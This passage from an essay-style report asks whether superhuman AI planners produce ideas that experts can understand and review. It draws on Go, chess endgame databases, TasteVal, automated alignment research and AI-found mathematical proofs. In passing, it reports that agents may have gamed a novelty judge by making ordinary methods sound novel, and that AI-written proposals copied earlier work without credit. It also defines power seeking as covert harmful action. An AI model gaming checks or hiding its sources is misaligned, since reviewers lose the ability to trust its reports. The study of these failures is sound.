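The two studies disagree by eight months about when the change began, but both find that professionals were improving within two years of AlphaGo's victory, soon after they had a program they could use themselves. They learned much less from watching a superhuman player's games than from using a program. Leela Zero did not explain its moves in words, but players could try their own move and immediately see how the program would punish it.

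### Do professionals now play alike?

*A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) cites interviews with Korean players by Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review. Many told her that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what AI suggests. The Chinese champion Ke Jie complained in 2021 that it was painful to keep seeing the same openings. A 2022 study by the Korean league found that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matched AI's choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%.

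This need not contradict the rise in novelty, because the two findings rest on different measures. The Go database compares exact sequences, so two openings can count as different even if they follow the same plan with the stones placed in a different order. Players could also have left the old openings in the years after 2016 and then settled on a new shared set. In the middle game, which has too many possibilities to memorise, players still rely on their own judgement.

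The interviews also cast doubt on how much the players understand. Kim Chae-young, one of the top female professionals, sees a winning probability for each move on her screen but no explanation. Learning from AI, she said, is "more about developing a gut feeling" than about reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, said that top players had not yet worked out the general principles behind AI's moves. In Go, many experts can apply a machine's ideas to new positions without being able to state them. Some human skills have always been hard to put into words, but someone reviewing a plan usually has to write down why it should work.

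### Solutions with nothing to learn except the answer

A computation finished in 2010 showed that any of the Rubik's cube's roughly 43 quintillion positions can be solved in 20 turns or fewer. People who solve the cube quickly usually take 50 to 60 turns. They work in stages, for example by completing the first two layers and then arranging the last, so an onlooker can see progress. A shortest solution typically has no such stages, so the cube looks scrambled until a few turns before the end. Anyone can check the solution by performing it, but studying it will not help much with the next scramble.

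Chess endgame databases are a similar case. They contain perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Programs build them backwards, listing every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force one of those checkmates on the next move, and so on until no positions remain. Often there is no shorter explanation for why a move wins than the full calculation, which covers every possible reply.

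Grandmasters have found these databases hard to play against. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built one for king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win. He challenged Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, to win with the queen against it. Browne had to capture the rook or give checkmate within 50 moves, the limit after which the defender can claim a draw. He began from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, and failed. After some weeks of study he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

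Thompson's later databases also overturned the long-held view that a king and knight could usually draw against a king and two bishops. They showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves. Experts easily accepted this result but found the winning technique very difficult. The English grandmaster John Nunn spent years studying databases and wrote books on the patterns he found, so some endings did turn out to be teachable. But in one seven-piece position, a forced checkmate takes 549 moves, and a strong player can watch long stretches of it without seeing what the moves accomplish.

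The 2023 version of the AlphaZero study excluded positions that endgame databases had already solved, so Schut and colleagues never asked their grandmasters to learn play from these databases. AlphaZero has to fit its experience of millions of games into one network, so it must rely on recurring patterns, which people can learn from examples. A database stores every position separately and needs no patterns. How easily experts could learn from a superhuman planner may therefore depend on whether it found its plan by judgement or by exhaustive calculation.

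People have learned one thing from the cube programs, which is a useful intermediate goal. Competitors who have an hour to find a short solution often get below 30 turns, and some of their best techniques aim for an intermediate arrangement that a family of solving programs also uses. A list of shortest solutions would not have helped them in the same way.

### Learning afterwards and judging beforehand

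| Kind of novelty | What experts absorbed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Known plan | Nothing new, since professionals already played many of the program's moves | No time |
| New combination | Some of AlphaZero's chess ideas, but very little of the shortest cube solutions or the longest endgame wins | About an hour for a partial gain in chess |
| Revalued option | Go openings that tradition had rejected, and the verdict that two bishops beat a knight | One to two years for clear gains in Go |
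| New element | No clear case | Unknown |

Experts had the most trouble following plans made entirely of ordinary moves, such as solutions to a Rubik's cube or a 549-move checkmate. Yet they absorbed whole openings that contradicted what their teachers had told them. So the ranking from known plan to new element doesn't predict how hard a plan will be to understand. Length matters, and so does whether the plan divides into stages that each achieve something a person can name.

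Go players also had advantages that few reviewers have. They already knew the program was stronger, so they could ask why a move was good without first asking whether it was. They could test any alternative in seconds for free, and they did so for years. A health ministry that receives a vaccination plan has one example and must decide whether to adopt it before learning the outcome.

The grandmasters' scores before they studied AlphaZero's answers come closer to the ministry's position. They found a quarter of the moves. But finding a move is harder than judging someone else's, as Christiano argued about research in general, so they would probably do better as reviewers. Nobody gave them that task, but researchers could show grandmasters AlphaZero's move next to a plausible mistake, without labels, and ask which one they would approve.

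## How original are the ideas that AI research systems propose?

Research gives AI systems more chance to produce new elements than Go or chess does, because a researcher can introduce a component that nobody has used before. The best evidence comes from research on AI itself, where a system can propose an experiment, run it as code and read the result without a laboratory.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

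In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. They published one similar problem that they did not use in the test. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the trained model predicts new text in each language, and all languages count equally. There are about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text.

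Jaffe and Sherburn split the research between two models to measure the quality of a model's ideas separately from its coding skill. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher never sees the code. It designs the next experiment from the report, and continues until it has used 40 hours on a single H100, a processor used to train AI. Other models check the messages in both directions so that the Coder doesn't make research decisions for the Researcher.

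The models were compared with a demanding human standard, the best expert attempt at each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to read about the topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts had the same Coder and computing budget as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), where efficiency is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for a person. After the full 40 hours of computing, however, its average improvement over a deliberately weak solution was only about 14% larger than the experts'.

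This kind of efficiency comes largely from knowing which experiments to skip. That knowledge matters more than speed when there are far more combinations than anyone can test. Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of this skill by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A simple baseline is to predict that each score will equal the previous one. Recent models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and a perfect forecaster, which would still make some errors because results vary randomly between runs.

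### What the experiments were made of

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined how new the experiments were. They took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the literature and give each submission one of four labels. They labelled the human experts' submissions in the same way. The labels roughly match three of the four kinds of novelty:

| TasteVal label | Meaning | Nearest kind of novelty | Human submissions | AI submissions |
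|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | Known plan | 20% | Most of those from attempts less than half as efficient as the experts |
| Composed | Joins published components, each used essentially as published, in a way that appears nowhere in the literature | New combination | 72% | Most of those from more efficient attempts |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | Between a new combination and a new element | 8% | Rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model |
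| Invented | Contains at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature | New element | 0% | None of 540 |

A Modified submission changes a known part. Watt's improvement of Newcomen's steam engine would probably get this label. No label matches the revalued option. A submission that revived an abandoned method would count as Tuned or Composed, because the labels depend on whether a component has appeared in print, not on what experts think of it. The patent codes had no label for the revalued option either.

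The shares of Composed and Modified submissions roughly rose with efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 experiments, including failed and rejected ones, from the most successful tenth of attempts, and found no Invented experiments among them either. So the models that matched or beat the experts mostly combined published parts, as the experts did.

The lack of inventions is less informative about the difference between people and machines, because the experts didn't invent anything either. There were only about two dozen human submissions, so even if one expert submission in ten were Invented, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none. Finding none among the 540 AI submissions would be unlikely if the true rate were above about one in 180, although these submissions all came from the same eight problems and so were not fully independent.

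### Shallow and deep optimisation

Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the models' progress to "shallow and moderate optimization". The distinction between shallow and deep comes from the study of how people and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) improve software. A shallow optimisation might adjust a setting or replace slow code with a faster standard routine, while a deep one needs a theoretical insight, an idea from another field or a new design.

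Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn the distinction into a simple model. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can only reach those below a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The left-hand term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the right-hand term covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

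Suppose the agent picks apples five times as fast as people for the same money but can reach only half of them. With a budget that would let people pick 63% of the apples, the agent picks just under 50%. With a fifth of that budget, the agent is ahead, picking 32% to people's 18%. Doubling the full budget takes people to 86% but gets the agent almost no more apples. A new model with a longer reach would make another quick gain and then slow down too.

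Cunningham and Shetty illustrate the difference with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One deep contribution, a new training procedure called Muon, reduced the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Another contestant borrowed a way of connecting layers from computer vision and saved 8%. AI systems made smaller contributions. One replaced loops in the code with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and another combined two operations and saved about 0.9%.

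A deep optimisation can consist entirely of known elements. The connections from computer vision dated from 2015, so using them in a language model was a new combination. Muon relies on the Newton–Schulz method, an older procedure for matrix calculations. If agents start to make deep optimisations, many of these could still be combinations of known parts.

This model defines a low apple as one that the agent can reach, so agents pick only low apples by definition. The useful questions are how much of the tree they can reach and how quickly that share is growing. TasteVal gives mixed evidence for the model. Opus 5.5's large lead in speed and small lead in final score resemble the quick early gains that the model predicts. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose best possible score is far beyond what experts achieve, so the scores had not reached a maximum. But if people can reach apples that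 the agent can't, they should eventually overtake it, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that a longer budget would let the experts do so.

### Agents that follow the literature

Agents in another study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more freedom to choose their methods. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. They tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief.

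Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score from a separate program. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum so they could build on one another's work.

Most of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed across all the runs followed the dominant approach in the literature for each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, in which a model takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage, 95% trained the model to prefer good answers over bad ones, mostly with one well-known technique. The agents could switch when another approach scored better, as they did for jailbreaks, which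 are users' tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

The set-up encouraged this convergence. All five agents read the same survey and saw which methods were winning on a leaderboard. These features probably helped the scores. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the best method closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%, and removing the forum lowered the result by about six points. Each comparison rests on a single run. Across the ten problems, the agents' scores kept improving while the variety of their ideas stayed level or fell slightly.

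Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the researchers could not. Chen and colleagues also picked the agents' best method from about 150 scored ones, so some of the agents' lead may be luck. Still, new teams of agents that started from a human idea did no better than teams that chose their own direction.

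The best human and AI ideas for reducing deception were similar. Both start from the observation that a model may know a fact but deny it under pressure, and both train the model to give the answer it would have given without the pressure. The human researcher proposed concentrating the training on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement they contained was true or false. These taught the model to respond to whether a statement was true, rather than contradict everything a user added. Both proposals mostly combine existing ideas in new ways, with small refinements that a specialist could follow from the written description.

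### Asking for more unusual ideas

Chen and colleagues then tried to make their agents more original. In two further runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, a model with web search read each proposal before training and rejected it unless it scored above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The agents could submit any number of new proposals.

| | Novelty of best method, normal run | Novelty of best method, familiar ideas rejected | Novelty of human idea |
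|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39 | 64 | 36 |
| Power seeking | 42 | 66 | 41 |

On the judges' scales, a score of 21 to 40 means a method is a close variant of published work or an obvious combination. A score of 61 to 80 means it differs substantially from published work, or uses a combination or new component that most researchers would not think to try. So rejecting familiar ideas made the winning methods much more original than both the agents' usual proposals and the human ones.

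Part of that increase was automatic, because the agents could only train methods that a judge had already scored above 60 for surprise, and the winning methods scored barely above that. With unlimited attempts, the agents may also have learned to make ordinary methods sound novel. Chen and colleagues also measured performance. On the scores that the agents were trying to improve, the more novel methods did better for sycophancy and about as well for power seeking. On an automated audit in which another model invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. With one run per problem, these results are only weak evidence that originality improves performance, but they do show that the agents could propose ideas beyond their usual ones.

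*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to find unusual ideas. Artiles and colleagues broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a method of evaluation. They then trained two small models, one to estimate whether a set of ideas could plausibly belong in the same paper, and the other to estimate whether any existing group of authors would be likely to combine them. Artiles and colleagues scored all of the roughly 3.4 million possible sets of three ideas using a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on being unlikely and 30% on being plausible. A language model turned the top 300 sets into research proposals.

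Artiles and colleagues' measure of variety gives 1 to a list of 300 identical ideas and 300 to a list of ideas with nothing in common. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 when asked 300 times for a novel and feasible combination of the same ideas. It scored 198 when it produced all 300 at once and could see its earlier choices, so its usual narrowness comes partly from how people ask it for ideas. Their method scored 225, and choosing sets at random scored 250. Human raters gave the method's ideas and Claude's the same score (4.03) and rated the random combinations almost as highly (3.75). Ten ideas from each source may have been too few for the ratings to separate good ideas from bad ones.

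Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the method can predict real research. They built it using only papers published before 2025, then checked its choices against 2,424 three-idea combinations from 2025 papers. The 10,000 sets it rated most plausible included 762 of them, compared with about 21 expected by chance. When they gave 40% of the weight to unlikeliness, it found fewer combinations (453) but more that had never appeared together in an earlier paper (40, compared with 29 without that weighting and 12 by chance). At 90%, it found none. This suggests that only a moderate preference for unlikely ideas helps the method find new combinations that researchers are about to try. As Artiles and colleagues acknowledge, the method can only recombine ideas already in its papers.

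Without such methods, the ideas that AI systems propose tend to stay close to their starting point. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, using five language models and five systems for proposing research. Each attempt started from five related papers, and the instructions asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a research question that was not in the five papers, though 90.4% used a method that was not in them. Within each research area, the ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers, as measured by text similarity. They also covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the following year's research, compared with 36.5% for later human papers that cited the starting papers.

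These figures probably exaggerate the difference between AI systems and people. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers in passing and be about something else, whereas the systems had to build on all five. A method may also count as new in this study because it wasn't in those five papers, even if it is standard elsewhere. Four of the five language models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, the internal numbers a model learns in training. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, proposed the least varied ideas, but they resembled human papers that were cited about as often as the later human work.

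Jaffe and Sherburn saw a similar habit in older models. Models such as OpenAI's o1 often struggled to improve much on their first solution, and typically just adjusted its settings. Newer models kept improving their solutions for longer. In 43% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 raised its score after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% for GPT-5. But Fable 5.1 was worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

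### Who decides whether an idea is new?

In most of these studies, a language model judged novelty, usually by searching the literature. The model can mistake a borrowed idea for a new one if it misses the source, or a new idea for a familiar one if it finds resemblances too readily.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for similarities to existing work in 50 research documents written by AI systems. Earlier evaluations had instead asked experts how novel and feasible the ideas were. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. None of these documents acknowledged their sources, and automatic plagiarism detectors did not catch them. A reviewer who mistakes such a proposal for a new idea would overlook earlier work that may already show whether the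 method works.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested the automatic novelty checks that AI research systems use to filter their ideas. They rewrote each of 95 recent papers as four disguised proposals, 380 in total. A good check should reject a disguised proposal when the original paper is available for comparison and accept it when the original has been removed. They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that a good check should accept, each matching work that researchers published later.

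Several checks failed badly. One rejected all 380 disguised proposals, but it also rejected 359 of them after the original was removed, along with 96% of the ideas that researchers later published. Another rejected nothing. The best existing check caught 368 of the disguised proposals and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the later-published ideas. Liu and colleagues designed a new check that compares each claim in a proposal separately with earlier work. It caught 367 and wrongly rejected 1.5%. Automatic checks can therefore work, but their verdicts mean little until someone has tested them on ideas whose history is known.

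This matters for TasteVal's finding of no inventions. A strict judge could always find an earlier paper that resembles a component, particularly if it has up to 100 steps to search, as Fable 5.0 did. The result also depends on how finely the judge divides an idea into components, as it did with the bifurcated needle and the patent codes. One could test this by describing Muon to the same judge, letting it see only papers published before October 2024, and asking for a label. If it labeled Muon Composed or Modified, the Invented category might be so strict that even influential human contributions would not qualify, and the absence of Invented submissions would not be surprising.

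Models may also be biased towards their own output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their tests, where the same model wrote the proposals and judged them. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by averaging the scores of three models, but all three were versions of Claude, as were the agents that proposed the methods.

### Efficiency without invention, or a limit that may pass

On one interpretation, these systems show what superhuman planning will look like. Opus 5.5 used published components to choose experiments more efficiently than the best experts, and the agents in the alignment study beat human researchers with methods mostly from the literature. Stronger systems used more new combinations and fewer known recipes, as one would expect if a planner's advantage lies in recombining human knowledge more thoroughly. If so, a system could become much better than people at research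 while using few components that reviewers had never seen.

The other interpretation is that these systems have not yet had the opportunity or ability to invent. Modified submissions were rare in TasteVal until GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be the start of a trend towards deeper changes. The results with rejected proposals also show that changing the instructions can produce more unusual ideas from the same model.

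The tests probably favoured recombination. A new component often performs worse at first than established ones, which researchers have had years to improve. A researcher with 40 hours of computing would usually do better to combine existing methods, and the human experts made the same choice. The alignment agents had even less time, since each method had to work after about 30 minutes of training. TasteVal also gave its researchers a clear score that took a few minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. Both studies also set the problems in advance, so neither tested whether a system could find a worthwhile question that nobody had asked.

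Quick feedback does not always lead to familiar methods. AlphaGo Zero got a clear result after every game and still found new corner sequences. But it played millions of games, so it could explore moves that usually lost, whereas Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt. A research system that could run far more experiments might have more reason to try unfamiliar components, while one working on drug trials or railways would have even less reason to do so.

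Current systems are therefore weak evidence about what much stronger ones would do. Both views of a superhuman planner predict few new elements at this stage, and they disagree about what happens as systems improve. The evidence so far fits the recombination view slightly better, because the models overtook the experts without inventing anything. But Opus 5.5 is only modestly ahead of the best people on small problems, and a planner several times better might behave differently. Mathematics is a harder test, because a computer can check a proof however unfamiliar its ideas are, and AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

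## Do AI's mathematical results rest on new ideas or known methods?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Mathematics is the field where AI has most clearly gone beyond human results. It is also a good place to test whether stronger systems tend to leave human practice behind, because a proof can be valid however odd its steps look.

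The four kinds of novelty apply fairly easily to mathematics. An existing solution counts as a known plan. An example of a revalued option is looking for a counterexample to a conjecture that mathematicians believed. A new element would be a concept or technique with no precedent in the literature.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom hoped that techniques Erdős never knew would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones. In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", although some had old solutions that nobody had noticed.

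*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 Erdős problems still marked open in December 2025. Aletheia's own checker kept 212 answers. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, judging 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

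Eight of those 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of these in the literature and solved the other three problems itself before the human team found the earlier solutions. The remaining five solutions seemed to be new. The team had counted nine as new until it searched the literature more carefully, and Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had also found these five but not bothered to publish them. They think none of the five deserves its own research paper. One follows immediately from published theorems. The most interesting, to problem 1051, uses a classical idea, but they could not trace the solution to any particular human argument.

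The figure of 13 out of 700 is not a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include both proofs and references that Aletheia looked up, and that the 700 include problems labeled open only because nobody had updated them. Other early AI solutions also seem to involve known problems or methods. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and problem 728 was solved with known methods.

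Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without attribution. Gupta and Pruthi found similar copying in AI-written research proposals.

### Unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He arranged the points in a square grid, which gives slightly more pairs than points, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. That is, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of such pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

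An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and each wrote a commentary on it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. A circle of radius √5 around a grid point passes through 8 other grid points, a circle of radius √65 through 16, and a circle of radius √1105 through 32. The number 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and all three primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each extra prime of this type doubles the number of points at the same distance, but the grid has to grow to make room for the larger circle. Shrinking the grid then makes that distance one unit.

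Number theorists treat the grid points as a number system, the Gaussian integers. The natural way to improve on Erdős's result is to choose a richer number system and, as he did, use more and more primes. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this is discouraging because every system gives the same result as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The OpenAI model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of number systems of higher and higher dimension.

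Most of what the proof needed was already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build an endless series of number systems that do not become too sparse as they grow. Hendrik Lenstra had used such series to construct codes, and Litsyn and Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres. The step that produces many points at the same distance resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. According to Alon and colleagues, the novel parts include letting the dimension grow without limit in this problem and two short lemmas that turn the high-dimensional pattern into points on a plane.

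The improvement is tiny. In one explicit version, the count exceeds n^(1+ε) with ε about 6 × 10^−38, so the extra factor n^ε doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. It still refutes the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed ε > 0.

Noga Alon thinks it is fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Bloom suggests they missed the answer because few people would spend serious time on the conjecture, try to disprove it although Erdős believed it, persist with other number systems, and also know enough of a distant field to see that its theorems would complete the disproof. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited dimension. He thought of letting the dimension grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. So the disproof combines known methods in a new way, and it depended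 on pursuing an option that at least one expert had considered and set aside.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same nine people would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier and told them to look for one. Her claim is hard to test because they had already seen the answer when she made it. But they understood the proof quickly, and within about a week human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another conjecture, whereas Go professionals took much longer to learn from AlphaGo.

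### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squashes space near a point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, meaning that nearby inputs give different results. The Jacobian conjecture held that such a map is reversible over the whole space.

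On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables, which came from work with the model Claude Fable:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A student could check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the day of the announcement.

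In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao considers it very unlikely that brute force would find such a map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 possible terms have to cancel, but the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each.

The explanation mathematicians have since found starts from school algebra. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. A map that multiplies the two factors therefore sends three different inputs to the same cubic. But the map is reversible near each of these inputs. If the linear factor has its root near 1 and the quadratic has roots near 2 and 3, it remains clear which root belongs to which factor when the cubic changes slightly.

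This map has too many variables. Cutting it down to three usually leaves a set of inputs that isn't equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, but one type of cut leaves a set that is. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

The example is a new combination of old parts, and experts can recognise it once it is explained. The explanation shows that familiar ideas are enough to understand the map, but people worked it out after the fact, so it reveals little about how Fable found the map. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

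### Record elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation in which the square of one variable equals a cubic in another. Number theorists study its solutions in whole numbers and fractions, and can combine two solutions to make a third. The curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. In 2024 Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, the first new record in 18 years.

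Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed finding an elliptic curve of rank 30 among its open problems. In *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, it said it hoped that an AI would need a useful new idea to find one. Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found a curve of rank at least 30, and by 23 August 2026 had found one of rank at least 31. Bischoff's *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* contrasts the years mathematicians had spent searching with the days Claude took.

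*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that the searches behind the new records used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so they did not produce the hoped-for new idea. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on Mastodon, announced that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. Among the famous results, this is the clearest case of AI following a known plan, because the AI system beat the best human result by doing what people already did, only faster. Elkies could then use the same technique to retake the record.

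### Fluid flow and a dispute about sources

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds, one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

A few hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described the progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. So one of the two projects continued a human line of research.

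The source of OpenAI's method is in dispute. Buckmaster claims that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work and denies that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from an approach that people had already worked out. If OpenAI is right, the agents found the method themselves, though the programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa already pointed to an approach to the problem. In either case, the method seems to have human precursors, but the system would deserve more credit for choosing it if OpenAI is right. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger result that needs no outside force.

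### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In March 2026, Tao said mathematicians prized such problems partly because they were fairly sure a solution would take a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas nobody had connected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes this remark and reports Tao's more recent guess that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude.

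The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws partly on known methods. Sergei Stepanov had found an argument for an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. It counts how many times something vanishes, a step with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof imitates that step with theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, the proof chains together about √x theta lifts to control the primes up to x, so primes up to a million require about a thousand. Claude suggested that length after Alpöge had steered it towards combining two ideas from a simpler problem. The guide also lists Galois representations and other established tools of number theory among the proof's ingredients.

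It is harder to say whether this is new mathematics. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that no new kind of mathematics was needed, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares the approach with Deep Blue's brute-force search. But Zador is not a mathematician, and the atlas relies on an automatic analysis of the text and code. Williams thinks it is impossible to judge yet, because the proof is 17 million lines of rough computer code. Arthur counts an invention as radically novel if it uses a principle that is new to its purpose, as PCR did. The thousand-link chain might meet that standard. Among the four kinds of novelty, it would be a new combination unless mathematicians find something in the code that doesn't derive from earlier work.

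| Result | Ingredients people already had | What was new | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves of rank 30 and 31 | Elkies's 2006 search technique | The curves themselves | Known plan |
| Unit distances | Erdős's grid, endless series of number systems | Fixing the primes while the number system grows | New combination and revalued option |
| Jacobian conjecture | Multiplying and factoring polynomials | A cut that leaves exactly three variables | New combination |
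| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Probably the programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Disputed | Probably a new combination |
| Riemann hypothesis | Stepanov's argument, theta lifts, Galois representations | Very long chains of theta lifts | New combination, or possibly a new element |

The table shows no clearly new element, and none appeared among the experiments in TasteVal. This finding is less certain than it looks, because experts searched for precedents after they knew the answer, and almost any argument resembles an earlier one. Tsimerman warns against looking at a completed proof and declaring it obvious.

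### Counterexamples, proofs and hints

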